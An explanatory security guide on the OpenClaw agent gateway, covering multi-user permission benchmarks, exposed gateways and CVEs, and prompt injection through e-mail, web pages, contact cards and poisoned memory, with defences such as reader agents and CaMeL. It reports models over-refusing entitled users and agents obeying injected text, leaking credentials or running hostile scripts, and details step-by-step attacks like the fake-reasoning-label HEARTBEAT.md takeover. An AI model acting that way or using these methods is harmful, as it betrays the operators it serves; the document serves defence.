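|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer tools in groups | The tools the agent can use there | Memory, files and gateway | A few settings |
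| Sandboxed groups | Commands run for groups | Memory and gateway | Settings and container software |
| Second agent, same gateway | Workspace, instructions and tools | Gateway and, by default, access to sessions | A second agent to configure |
| Second gateway, other system user | Files, credentials and sessions as well | The machine | Another program to update, and new accounts |
| Second gateway, other machine | The machine as well | Any accounts the operator reuses | Another computer or server |

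For the family calendar, a second agent without access to a shell or private files is probably enough. The company's Slack workspace needs a second gateway, preferably on a company machine, because the operator doesn't know all 59 colleagues well and people he has never met will join.

### Permissions for each user inside one agent

Researchers are also trying to make one agent safe for several people with different rights. Relying on the model to enforce those rights is weak protection. Chat models usually have a single user role, so software that serves several people has to write their names into the text, and the model has to infer from that text who is asking and what they may see.

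*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 26 models do this. In one part of its benchmark, Muses-Bench, the model guards confidential information, such as a salary database that a human resources director may see but an engineer may not. Some users lie about their authority. The model gets a privacy score for how well it withholds the information from people without permission and a utility score for how well it serves people with permission, both out of 100.

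| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

A model that refused everyone would have perfect privacy and no utility, so the two scores have to be considered together. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol protected the information partly by withholding it from people who were entitled to it. GLM-5.3 did well on both measures, which shows that good privacy doesn't require poor utility. But even its score of 98.1 would worry someone who shared an agent with a stranger for months.

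Privacy scores also tended to fall as conversations continued. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth. Ash's gradual concessions fit the same pattern. One refusal in a quick test is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

In these tests, another language model played the users, and the personas and records were invented. Human reviewers found a sample of 60 cases mostly realistic, but Yang and colleagues say the scenarios can't cover the full range of real organisations.

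Software outside the model could enforce the permissions instead. In *Harness-MU*, Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) built such a system and tested it on Muses-Bench with four models. Before the model runs, the software looks up which protected information each user may receive. It then plans what to grant or refuse and has the model write each user's reply separately, without access to the other users' conversations. Finally, it searches each reply for protected words or numbers and replaces the reply with a refusal if it contains any that the user isn't allowed to see.

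With this system, none of the four models leaked protected information in the access tests. For the DeepSeek model, privacy rose from 0.926 to 1.000 on a scale from 0 to 1, and utility rose from 0.597 to 0.989. Before the final search, DeepSeek's privacy score was 0.932, so most of the privacy gain seems to have come from the search rather than the separate conversations.

The perfect privacy score is weaker evidence for the design than it seems, because the software had a list of the protected strings in advance and the benchmark counted a leak only when one of them appeared in a reply. A model that wrote "a little over two hundred thousand" instead of the exact salary could pass both the software's search and the benchmark. The gain in utility is better evidence, since searching for forbidden strings can't make a model more helpful.

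*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a stricter separation, in which each user has their own context, memory, tool calls and tool results. It argues that this stops one user's data from affecting what the agent does for another. The separation would prevent the leak in the laboratory if the tools also kept users separate. If two users' commands run under one system account, either user may still be able to reach the other's files.

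These systems are better suited to a company database, where someone has already recorded who may see each field, than to a personal agent. To use Harness-MU at home, an operator would have to list every name, number and phrase that his sister must not see, which would be more work than giving her an agent on another machine.

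## Closing the agent's own network connections

Chat allowlists apply only to messages that come through an adapter. The gateway also accepts direct connections from OpenClaw's control page, its command-line program, phone apps and other machines. Someone who logs in this way has the operator's power even if every chat channel blocks them.

Luz (2026) reports in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* that, in February, a caller with administrator rights could give the agent instructions, read the history of every session, send messages from the agent's chat accounts and send commands to connected devices. The caller could also create scheduled jobs, install skills and rewrite the configuration.

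The operator can't issue a limited version of the gateway's shared token or password. As of May 2026, according to OpenClaw, a program that used either one to call the gateway's web interface got full operator rights, even if it requested fewer. A script that only sends a daily reminder would therefore have full operator rights too.

### The safe arrangement

The gateway should listen only on its own machine and require a long random token. An operator who is elsewhere should connect through a private network.

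A program that accepts network connections can listen on all of the machine's addresses or only some of them. The loopback address, usually 127.0.0.1, works only within the machine, so other computers can't connect to it directly. On a normal installation, OpenClaw listens on this address by default, on port 18789, with the setting `gateway.bind: "loopback"`.

A token is safer than a password because people choose passwords that attackers can guess. Luz's team made more than 300 guesses a second against a gateway, enough to try 100,000 likely passwords in under six minutes. A random token of 32 hexadecimal characters has 2^128 possible values, so finding it at the same speed would take about 10^28 years on average.

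As of May, the setup program created a token automatically, and the gateway refused live connections if no login method was configured. Older installations need checking, because *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) reports that authentication was off by default until late January. The command `openclaw doctor --generate-gateway-token` creates a token. The similarly named setting `gateway.remote.token` only stores the token that a machine sends to another gateway, so it doesn't protect that machine's own gateway.

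For remote access, OpenClaw recommends Tailscale, which joins a person's devices into a private network. Tailscale's Serve feature passes connections from that network to the gateway, which can keep listening only on loopback. With Serve, OpenClaw by default accepts a Tailscale identity in place of the token for the control page and live connections, so the operator's Tailscale login needs as much protection as the token. An operator who doesn't trust all the software on the gateway's machine should set `gateway.auth.allowTailscale` to false and require the token as well.

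### What the alternatives need

| Arrangement | Who can try to connect | Further protection |
|---|---|---|
| Local network | Every device on the home or office network | Token, encryption and a firewall that admits only chosen addresses |
| Container port | Possibly the whole internet, depending on how the operator publishes the port | Token, and a port published only to the local machine or blocked in Docker's own firewall rules |
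| Reverse proxy | Anyone who can reach the proxy | Login, correct address headers and no direct access to the gateway |
| Public address | Anyone | All of the above that apply, and prompt updates |

On a local network, devices such as cameras that nobody updates and guests' phones can try to log in. The gateway may also announce itself to them. In full mode, the announcement includes whether the machine accepts remote logins and the path to the program, which reveals the operator's username. The default mode omits these details, and an operator who doesn't need automatic discovery can turn the announcements off.

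Discovery has also put the connecting machine at risk. According to GitLab's *GHSA-3cw3-5vxw-g2h3* (2026), OpenClaw's remote setup saved a discovered gateway's address without asking the user to confirm it. Someone on the same network could presumably have advertised a fake gateway and collected the user's credentials.

Inside a container, the loopback address belongs to the container, so a gateway that listens only there can't receive connections from the host. That is probably why OpenClaw's container images listen on more addresses. When the operator publishes the port, Docker forwards the traffic using its own rules, so a firewall rule that would protect an ordinary program may have no effect. The operator can publish the port only on the host's 127.0.0.1, or put the restriction in the `DOCKER-USER` rules, which Docker applies first. IPv6 needs its own set of rules.

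A public address attracts attackers quickly. In January, Fogel and Cohen put a honeypot, or decoy gateway, on port 18789. The first probes arrived within minutes, and within hours attackers were using methods adapted to the gateway's protocol. A strong token protects against guessing, but not against flaws in the gateway's connection code, which has more security advisories than any other part of OpenClaw.

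### When internet traffic looked local

Early versions of OpenClaw automatically trusted connections from the same machine. Anyone who can run programs on the operator's computer already has much of his access, so this seems reasonable unless the machine also runs a reverse proxy, a web server that receives requests and passes them to another program. The proxy makes a new local connection to the gateway for each request, so the gateway could treat a visitor from anywhere on the internet as a local user.

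In January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, found hundreds of exposed gateways by searching Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, for the page title "Clawdbot Control". Xcitium's *ClawdBot Security Flaw Exposes 900+ AI Gateways Worldwide* dates his discovery to 23 January. *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)* (2026) quotes him as saying that eight of those he examined by hand had no authentication and gave full access to run commands and view the configuration. The others had varying levels of protection.

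MITRE (2026) reports that a researcher who found such gateways obtained credentials for connected applications. By typing requests into the chat page, the researcher also got the agent to use its skills and gained root access, the highest level of privilege, inside the container. According to Krebs on Security, O'Reilly warned that an intruder could also hide messages from the operator or change the agent's replies before the operator saw them.

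*fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy (#1795)*, by orlyjamie (evidently O'Reilly's username) and Steinberger, describes the repair. Proxies usually add a header, a labelled line in the request, with the visitor's original address. If the gateway finds such a header on a connection from a proxy that the operator hasn't listed as trusted, it no longer treats the connection as local. If authentication is also off, it refuses the connection. The repaired code looked for two common headers, so traffic through a tunnel that added neither would still have been treated as local.

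An operator who needs a proxy should list its address in `gateway.trustedProxies` and block every other route to the gateway. The proxy must also overwrite any address header the visitor sends, because if it only adds to that header, a visitor can supply a false local address. GitLab's *GHSA-844j-xrrq-wgh4* (2026) describes a flaw in which the gateway could accept such an address even when the operator had listed the trusted proxies.

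The developers had made the same assumption in OpenClaw's handler for BlueBubbles, a program that relays Apple's iMessage. The handler treated every webhook request from the local machine as authenticated. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026), someone who could reach the proxy could therefore send the handler false messages without the webhook password. When a proxy handles the login, OpenClaw now rejects connections from the same machine unless the operator explicitly permits them.

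### ClawJacked

A web page the operator opens can try to connect to his gateway, because his browser runs on the same machine. Luz's team at Oasis Security found that a page could log in by guessing the password. The flaw is popularly known as ClawJacked (TechRadar, *'A human-chosen password doesn't stand a chance'*).

Browsers normally stop one site from reading another site's responses. That rule doesn't cover WebSockets, connections that stay open so that both sides can keep sending messages. The browser tells the receiving program which site opened the connection, and the program has to decide whether to accept it. The attack worked as follows:

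1. The operator opened a hostile page, and its script connected to port 18789. In early 2026, Chrome, Edge and most Firefox installations allowed this without a prompt. Safari blocked it if the page used HTTPS.
2. The script identified itself as OpenClaw's command-line program. The gateway checked the originating site only for connections that claimed to come from the control page or web chat.
3. The script guessed passwords. The gateway had a limit of ten attempts a minute but exempted local connections.
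4. After a correct guess, the script registered as a new device. The gateway approved it without asking the operator, again because the connection was local.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026), which evidently describes the same flaw, calls it "serious, but conditional". The attack worked only if the operator opened the page and his password was guessable. A long random token would have stopped it at the third step.

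OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.25, less than 24 hours after Oasis reported it. The gateway now limits failed logins from browser pages even on the local machine. If the limit is still ten attempts a minute, trying 100,000 passwords would take about a week, and the page would have to stay open throughout. But a weak password is still risky, because OpenClaw counts failures separately for each originating site, and an attacker with many web addresses might go faster.

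### A stolen token and self-declared rights

A strong token didn't protect against CVE-2026-25253, a flaw in OpenClaw's control page. The page accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, connected immediately and sent it the stored token. A crafted link could therefore send the operator's token to an attacker's server, as OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) explains.

The attacker could then use the token to log in to the real gateway, change its sandbox and tool settings, and run commands on the machine. Listening only on loopback didn't help, because the attacker could reach the gateway through the operator's browser. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw by asking the user to confirm a new gateway address. An operator who sees that prompt after clicking a link should refuse. Anyone who may have opened such a link on an older version needs a new token, since the update doesn't invalidate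 a stolen one.

OpenClaw's Mac app also used to leak the shared token and password by putting them in the web address when it opened the control page. According to GitLab's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp*, the page then saved the token in browser storage, where scripts could read it.

Exploiting CVE-2026-22172 required a valid token or password. The gateway let some programs that logged in with one declare their own scopes, without checking whether they were entitled to them. According to GCVE's *GHSA-RQPP-RJJ8-7WV8* (2026), such a program could claim administrator rights and use them. Since version 2026.3.12, the gateway has removed declared scopes that aren't tied to an approved device or the control page.

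NVD's *CVE-2026-22172 Detail* (2026) lists a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 from the security company VulnCheck. That score probably overstates the danger for a personal agent, because only the operator should have the token. The vulnerability matters more to someone who gave the token to a dashboard or script and expected its rights to stay limited.

The same mistake affected installations where a proxy handled the login. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53821* describes how a restricted user could declare administrator rights when opening the control page. OpenClaw now gives such sessions no operator scopes by default unless they belong to an approved device.

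### How many gateways are exposed

Xcitium reported more than 900 exposed gateways in January 2026. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz reported that he and his colleagues at the security-ratings company Bitsight observed more than 30,000 instances between 27 January and 8 February.

Several differences could explain the gap. The program was spreading quickly, and its GitHub stars rose from 9,000 to over 100,000 in five days. A search for "Clawdbot Control" also misses control pages that carry one of the project's later names. Bitsight's figure covers 13 days, so it can include gateways that were online at different times, and it may count a machine twice if its address changed. Some of the gateways in any scan may be honeypots.

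Neither figure shows how many gateways let strangers in. A scan can find a control page that still requires a token, and O'Reilly found eight open gateways but didn't say how many he had examined, so we can't calculate a rate. Bitsight's count is good evidence that exposure was common in February, but it is too old to show how many gateways are exposed now.

### Paired devices and remote browser control

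Pairing a device with the gateway is a much bigger decision than approving someone's direct messages. A paired Mac, for example, can run commands for the gateway, so anyone who controls the gateway may be able to run programs on that Mac. Depending on the device and its permissions, they may also be able to take screenshots, use the camera or read contacts.

As of May 2026, once the operator approved a device's pairing, the device could by default run commands without asking him to approve each one. The operator can require approval in the Mac app's settings. If he doesn't need command execution, he can set it to "deny" and remove the pairing.

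The gateway automatically approves new devices that connect directly from its own machine. Devices on the local network or Tailscale normally need the operator's approval. An optional setting, `gateway.nodes.pairing.autoApproveCidrs`, can automatically approve devices that run commands if they connect from chosen network addresses. Most people pair devices so rarely that leaving it off causes little inconvenience.

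Remote browser control should be protected like the operator's own login. If the browser is signed in to his bank or e-mail, the agent can act in those accounts without knowing a password, and so can anyone who controls the agent. OpenClaw recommends giving the agent a separate browser profile, without password managers or synchronisation if possible. The browser's machine and the gateway should connect only through the private network. If the operator doesn't use remote browser control, he can turn it off with `gateway.nodes.browser.mode="off"`.

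### Checking which ports answer

The configuration file shows which address the gateway should use, but a router, a container or a forgotten tunnel can still expose the gateway. The operator therefore needs to test the connection from outside the network.

1. On the gateway's machine, list the listening ports with `ss -ltn` on Linux or `lsof -nP -iTCP -sTCP:LISTEN` on a Mac. Port 18789 should appear with 127.0.0.1 or its IPv6 equivalent, ::1. An entry with 0.0.0.0 or an asterisk means that the gateway accepts connections on every address.
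2. Find the public address of the machine or home router. Then connect a laptop to a phone's mobile data, turn off Tailscale on the laptop and run `nmap -sT -p 1-65535 <public-ip> --open`. This program tries every port and lists those that answer. A home connection will usually have none. A rented server will often have one for remote login and one or two for a web server.
3. If the machine has a public IPv6 address, repeat the scan with that address and the option `-6`, because the firewall may treat it differently.
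4. Scan the machine's local address from another device on the same network, which shows what a guest could reach.
5. Open any web address that leads to the gateway, including Tailscale Funnel addresses, in a private browser window on the outside laptop. Tunnels often need no open port at home, so the port scan can miss them. The gateway should refuse to connect without a valid login.

If a scan finds an unexpected open port, the operator should find the program behind it before changing anything. If it is the gateway, the operator should set it to listen only on loopback, turn off any port forwarding or tunnel that leads to it, restart the gateway and scan again.

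## Hostile text from people who cannot message the agent

An agent that takes orders from only one account can still act on a stranger's words, because its operator asks it to read things that other people wrote. When the operator asks "Is there anything urgent in my inbox?", that message passes the sender check, and the model then reads e-mails that never went through it. The people who sent them need no access to the agent and may not know it exists.

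### E-mail

In the test described earlier, Varonis got an agent to send out passwords by asking for them in an ordinary e-mail. Varonis calls this "agent phishing" and distinguishes it from indirect injection. The distinction matters for defence because a filter for hidden commands does not flag a polite request for the weekly customer export. Varonis accepts that some of its scenarios fall between the two.

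The best evidence that an agent can resist hostile text, however, comes from an open contest. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes how anyone could e-mail Fiu, Irarrázaval's OpenClaw agent, and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 e-mails, and none of them got the secrets. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a few written rules against revealing credentials, changing its own files, running commands or sending data out because of something in an e-mail.

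The true success rate would very probably be below 0.05% if those 6,000 attempts had been independent and of equal quality, but they weren't independent. After about 500 e-mails, Fiu noted in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. When it processed several e-mails together, the obvious attacks also made it more suspicious of the others, so Irarrázaval switched to a fresh context for each e-mail. He had told Fiu not to reply, so attackers learned almost nothing from a failed attempt.

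The two results are compatible because the agents had different jobs. The Varonis agent was set up to help colleagues, so a request for company data looked like part of its job. Fiu's job didn't require it to send anything to anyone. An agent that only sorts mail is closer to Fiu, especially with a strong model, but one that answers mail is closer to the Varonis agent.

An agent can also detect an attack too late. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, the security firm Salt Labs e-mailed hidden instructions to Manus, a commercial AI agent. Manus detected the first attempt and warned its user. The researchers then wrote their code in an obscure form of JavaScript, which Manus ran while trying to decode it. The warning appeared only afterwards. Manus no longer has this flaw.

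E-mail can also arrive through a channel the operator considers private. In *Prompt Injection via Telegram pipeline*, an OpenClaw user traced injected text to a setup that forwarded e-mail into Telegram. If the forwarding account is on the allowlist, any stranger who knows the e-mail address can start an agent turn.

### Web pages

McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, showed how a single web page could take lasting control of an agent. They work at HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, and published the demonstration on 3 February. It worked as follows:

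1. The user asked the agent to summarise a page that the researchers had written.
2. Text on the page imitated the labels that OpenClaw uses to set off the model's own reasoning, so the instructions looked like something the model had already decided.
3. The model ran a shell command that downloaded and started a script. OpenClaw didn't ask the user for approval, and no sandbox limited the command.
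4. The script added instructions to `HEARTBEAT.md`, a file that OpenClaw included in the standing instructions of every new conversation and, by default, told the model to act on every 30 minutes.
5. From then on, the agent regularly visited the researchers' server, looked for new tasks and carried them out. One task sent them the user's API keys and chat tokens, which OpenClaw stored as plain text.

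Closing the page or starting a new conversation wouldn't have helped, because the instructions were in the file. The attacker could also change the task at any time without sending the agent another message.

MITRE included the demonstration in its investigation of OpenClaw. McCauley and colleagues call such attacks "straightforward", but they give no success rate, and one working example is not enough to support that claim. The example does show what a single successful attack could lead to on a default installation in February.

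### Contact cards, locations and calendar entries

In June 2026, Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* reported that OpenClaw put some outside text into the prompt without marking it as untrusted. OpenClaw placed text from a fetched web page between markers, but inserted the name on a shared contact card into the middle of the user's own message.

The attacker sends the operator a contact whose name field contains a normal name, a long gap and an instruction. The chat app shortens long names, so the operator sees only the normal part. He forwards the contact to his agent, perhaps to find out more about the person's business, and the agent receives the whole field. OpenClaw used angle brackets to mark the start and end of the contact, but a name can contain the same characters, so the brackets did not reliably mark where the real name stopped.

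Imperva, a security company, tested this with a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent downloaded and ran a script from the researchers' server, which only created an empty file. The same method worked with the name in a vCard (a standard contact file) and with the text label on a WhatsApp location. A similar instruction hidden in an image failed. Imperva suggests that models are trained on many image attacks but few contact cards. This is plausible, but Imperva reports results for only one model and doesn't give success rates.

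OpenClaw fixed the problem in version 2026.4.23 by moving contact names, vCard fields and location labels into a separate block of untrusted data. Imperva found similar behaviour in other assistants. There is no common standard for turning a contact or location into text for a model, so each agent's developers have to think of every field themselves.

Calendar entries can also carry hostile text, since anyone who can send an invitation can write its title, location and description. In 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair used Google Calendar invitations to make Google's Gemini assistant control devices in a home. An operator can reduce this risk by setting the calendar to show only accepted invitations, and by giving the agent only event times if it doesn't need the descriptions.

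### Documents and logs

A shared document can change after the operator has checked it, as happened with the "constitution" that an outsider kept editing. As of September 2026, OpenClaw marks text it extracts from attached documents as untrusted. The label doesn't identify who wrote each paragraph, so a colleague's document with one hostile comment gets the same label as a document written entirely by a stranger.

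Even the agent's own logs can contain outside text. Eye Security found that OpenClaw logged unfiltered details from programs that tried to connect to its gateway, and that a program could insert almost 14,800 characters this way. The text does nothing by itself, but the agent may read it if an operator asks it to check the logs to find out why a connection failed. Eye Security says exploitation depends on this kind of context. Keeping the gateway off the public internet prevents most strangers from writing to the log.

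### What happens after one success

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of hostile content that an agent has already stored. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe (in test mode) and local files. In 12 scenarios, the agent could do something harmful, such as e-mail a passport scan to an attacker, refund every recent payment or delete its own files.

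In each test, the researchers first planted false information or a malicious skill, then made a request that could trigger the harm, usually in a new session. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation, and averaged the results over five runs.

The agent's stored content can be divided into three types. Knowledge is what the agent remembers, mainly in `MEMORY.md`. Identity is its rules, its personality and its description of the owner. Capability is its installed skills.

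| What was planted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

One knowledge attack stored a false claim that the owner regularly issued batches of refunds. When a later message asked for "the usual refund pass", the agent issued the refunds without checking. An identity attack listed the attacker's server as the owner's backup location. The agent still recognised that credentials were sensitive, but uploaded them because it treated the server as an approved destination.

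The capability figures combine two different results. When the hostile instruction was text in a skill's description, Opus 4.6 followed it in 3.3% of cases. When the harm was in a script that came with the skill, Opus ran it every time. A model can refuse a script because of its harmful code only if it reads the code first. GPT-5.4 sometimes did so and refused, but the attack still succeeded 77.1% of the time.

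These percentages show what an attacker gains once an injection succeeds, not the chance that a hostile e-mail will succeed. The researchers sent the planting messages over Telegram, as an ordinary user would, and installed the skills themselves. An outsider would first need an injection that gets the agent to write to its memory, and Irarrázaval's contest suggests that this can be difficult.

A false claim stored in the agent's memory lasts longer and is more likely to cause harm. With Opus, false information led to harm 40% of the time when it was in the current conversation and 80% of the time when it was already in the memory file. Each later request that fits the false memory is another chance for harm. Two such requests would raise the chance to 96% if they were independent, but real requests aren't, and the operator might notice the first incident. An attacker whose text is in memory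 can still wait for a suitable request, and doesn't need one if the text is in a file of scheduled tasks.

An agent may store an attack that it has just refused. ClawBeat's *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering* (2026), an AI-generated summary of research by the company IronCore Labs, reports that OpenClaw blocked hostile instructions but copied parts of them into its daily memory notes. In later sessions, the agent reportedly treated the notes as its own. The claim needs confirmation from a better source, but the mechanism is plausible because a note about a blocked e-mail can easily lose the warning that came with it.

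### Protecting the stored files

Wang and colleagues tested three written defences on Sonnet 4.5. Adding facts about risk to its memory reduced the average attack success rate to 49.6%, and adding safety rules to its instructions reduced it to 59.9%. A security skill with a checklist for risky actions worked best, reducing the success rate to 17.5% for knowledge attacks and 9.2% for identity attacks. Capability attacks still succeeded 63.8% of the time because malicious scripts bypassed the checklist.

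The checklist worked only when the researchers loaded it at the start of each session. When they only installed it, the agent didn't load the skill on its own, so knowledge attacks succeeded 71.7% of the time. An operator who installs a security skill should therefore check that the agent has loaded it.

Wang and colleagues also told the agents to propose any lasting change to their memory or identity files and wait for approval. Averaged over the four models, the share of attacks that got into the files fell from 87% to 5%. The share of harmless updates that got in also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. They conclude that such protection practically stops the agent from learning.

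That conclusion seems too pessimistic for a personal agent. The instruction required the agent to wait, so many of the harmless updates counted as blocked were presumably awaiting approval. An operator who adds a few facts a week can approve each one. Noticing a false entry among the true ones is harder. The rule is also only text, and Sonnet still did not follow it in 16.8% of the attacks.

McCauley and colleagues recommend a stricter version, in which the software prevents the agent from changing its own instructions and skills without the user's approval. They compare this to an old computer security rule that a program shouldn't be able to rewrite the instructions it is running.

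### Marking text as untrusted

OpenClaw puts markers around much of the outside text it gives to the model, and in many cases adds a security notice, a technique researchers call spotlighting. This gives the model useful information with almost no overhead, so it is worth leaving on. Settings called `allowUnsafeExternalContent` turn it off for Gmail, webhooks and scheduled jobs, but OpenClaw recommends using them only for short debugging sessions.

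Marking can fail because the software doesn't mark all outside text, as Imperva found with contacts. Outside text can also contain fake markers that make a hostile paragraph appear to come after the end of the untrusted block. OpenClaw removes exact copies of its own markers, but in February McCauley and colleagues got past this with copies that differed by a few characters. Given one page with these altered markers, the model ignored the user's request and ran code instead.

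Even perfect markers leave the model to decide whether to obey the marked text. They also disappear when the model rewrites that text. For example, if the model saves a sentence about a marked e-mail to memory, it may read that sentence the next week without the marker.

### Removing special tokens

Language models use special tokens to separate the parts of a conversation, for example to show where a user's message ends and the model's answer begins. If an attacker can insert one into an e-mail, the model may treat the rest of the e-mail as a system instruction or its own earlier answer.

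According to the September 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, special tokens written into outside text are mainly a danger for people who run a model on their own hardware, because some of the software for doing so treats the written form of a token as a real one. OpenClaw therefore removes the tokens of several common model families, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, from text marked as coming from outside. OpenAI and Anthropic filter requests to their own models.

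The filter is ordinary code that reliably removes the strings on its list and no others, so it doesn't stop an attack written in normal sentences, like the e-mail from "Dan". In February, OpenClaw also didn't remove its own reasoning labels from outside text, which is why the imitation in the HiddenLayer demonstration worked. OpenClaw describes the filter as a fix for one specific bypass and still relies mainly on access checks, sandboxes and limits on tools for protection.

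### A reader agent and one hostile e-mail

OpenClaw also recommends a reader agent, a second agent that reads untrusted content and passes a summary to the main one. The reader has either no tools or read-only tools, so a successful injection can do little there. The main agent keeps its tools but never sees the original text.

Suppose the operator asks his main agent to deal with whatever his suppliers need this week. One e-mail contains an invoice for €1,840, due on 30 October. The e-mail also says the supplier has a new accounting address and needs copies of all this year's invoices sent there, but the address belongs to an attacker.

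1. The gateway sends the e-mail to the reader. The reader has no mail tool and no access to the invoices, so it couldn't send them even if it tried.
2. The reader writes a summary: "Invoice for €1,840, due 30 October. The supplier has a new accounting address and needs copies of this year's invoices."
3. The main agent receives the summary. The text now comes from another of the operator's agents, and it may no longer have the markers that were around the e-mail.
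4. The operator asked for his suppliers' needs to be met, so the main agent finds the invoices and sends them to the attacker.

The reader summarized the e-mail accurately, so the summary includes the attacker's request. If the injection had also taken over the reader, the attacker could have chosen the wording of the summary. ClawBeat's *Hidden Prompts Trick AI Into False Email Summaries* (2026), another AI-generated summary, describes a Dark Reading report on hidden text in e-mails that made AI assistants produce false summaries.

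A reader still helps because it stops attacks that depend on running a command while the model reads the e-mail, and its summary usually drops hidden text and imitation markers. The operator can remove most of the remaining risk by reading the summary himself, instead of passing it to the main agent, and then telling the agent what to do. An attacker would then have to fool him as well.

He can also replace the free-text summary with a form that ordinary code checks. The reader fills in an amount, a date and a supplier chosen from the operator's own list, and the software rejects anything else. A request to send invoices doesn't fit any of those fields. If the form accepted any text as the supplier's name, the attacker could put the request there, as in Imperva's contact cards. The form can't stop a false amount, so the operator still has to check the invoice before paying.

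By default, OpenClaw lets agents message each other, which can weaken this arrangement because a reader agent that keeps its messaging tools could send the main agent anything. The operator should turn the feature off or list the permitted pairs in `tools.agentToAgent.allow`. As of September, an empty list allowed every pair. The reader agent also needs its own workspace so that it can't write to the main agent's memory. When mail triggers the agent automatically, OpenClaw creates a separate session for each message, but the agent handling it still has access to the same tools and files.

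Splitting the work between two agents isn't enough by itself to protect against hostile text. Varonis' test agent consisted of two agents that handed tasks to each other, and it still sent out the passwords.

### Keeping outside text from choosing actions

A more thorough approach is to fix the list of actions before any model reads the untrusted text. Willison proposed an early version in 2023, with one model that could use tools and another that read untrusted text. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich developed the idea into a system called CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

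In CaMeL, the first model sees only the operator's request and writes a short program for it. If the operator asks the agent to add a supplier's invoice to the payment list, the program might find the latest e-mail from the supplier, extract the amount and due date, and add them to the list. A second model, which has no tools, reads the e-mail and returns those two values. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks a policy, such as one that forbids sending private files to an address taken from an e-mail.

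The hostile e-mail can't add a step to this program, because the first model never receives the request for copies and the second can only return values for the program to use. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and online tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system, which is a fairly small loss of usefulness.

Even with CaMeL, a hostile e-mail can supply a false amount or a misleading summary for the operator to read. Someone also has to write the policies, and if the policies require approval too often, people start to approve without looking. CaMeL also works poorly when the operator wants the agent to follow instructions in the content it reads. If the operator says "do what my accountant asks in her last e-mail", the first model can't write the program in advance because the actions are in the e-mail.

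FIDES, a later system from Microsoft researchers, allows more tasks because it lets the agent plan as it goes along. It labels every piece of data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and blocks an action if untrusted data has influenced it in a way the policy forbids. The protection again depends on the policy, so if the operator allows text in an untrusted e-mail to determine who receives a message, an attacker can still choose the recipients.

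The measures OpenClaw recommended in September 2026 don't include these designs. For a regular task such as recording invoices, an operator can get much of the benefit with an ordinary script. The script fetches the mail, asks a model without tools for the amount and date, checks that the answers are a number and a date, and writes them to a spreadsheet. It can't do anything else, which is acceptable for invoices but not for a general assistant.

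### Whether injection alone is a vulnerability

OpenClaw's maintainers and some security researchers disagree about how to classify these attacks. In February 2026, OpenClaw listed prompt injection attacks as out of scope for security reports, with no exceptions. Its later wording excludes them unless they also get past a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. The documentation from May and September has the same exception.

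The maintainers' position is reasonable. They assume that someone can manipulate the model, so they learn little from another example. If the operator has allowed the agent to run any command and hostile text persuades it to run one, no code has malfunctioned and there may be nothing specific to repair. Without some limit on what counts as a vulnerability, every new wording that fools a model could become a separate one. OpenClaw's maintainers also complain about the volume of AI-generated reports they receive.

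The rule doesn't exclude every attack that begins with an injection. OSV lists an accepted flaw in which a manipulated model could change protected gateway settings because the OpenClaw check meant to stop it failed.

McCauley and colleagues object to the design the rule assumes. OpenClaw leaves most security decisions to the model and, by default, runs commands without approval or a sandbox. An attack on an installation with those defaults has no boundary to break, so the least protected installations produce the fewest qualifying reports. The February policy also excluded reports that require write access to trusted files such as `MEMORY.md`. That exclusion would make sense if only the operator could write to those files, but the agent can too, and a stranger's text may influence what it writes.

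According to a report on the Full Disclosure mailing list, an ordinary member of a Discord group, with no access to the gateway, could ask the agent to attach a file from the operator's machine. The reporter says they submitted this on 21 March 2026 and that OpenClaw's founder changed the code the next day to restrict which folders the agent could attach files from. OpenClaw released the change on 23 March but closed the report as "not a vulnerability, out of scope" and didn't tell the reporter about the fix. This account comes only from the reporter. If it is accurate, the maintainers thought the behaviour should be changed but didn't think it needed an advisory.

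OpenClaw's own statements make the position harder to follow. On its security programme page, OpenClaw promises that "Nothing is out of scope" and lists indirect injection among the threats the programme covers. The promise seems to mean that OpenClaw will examine every part of the project, not that it will accept every kind of report as a vulnerability, but a researcher could easily read it the second way.

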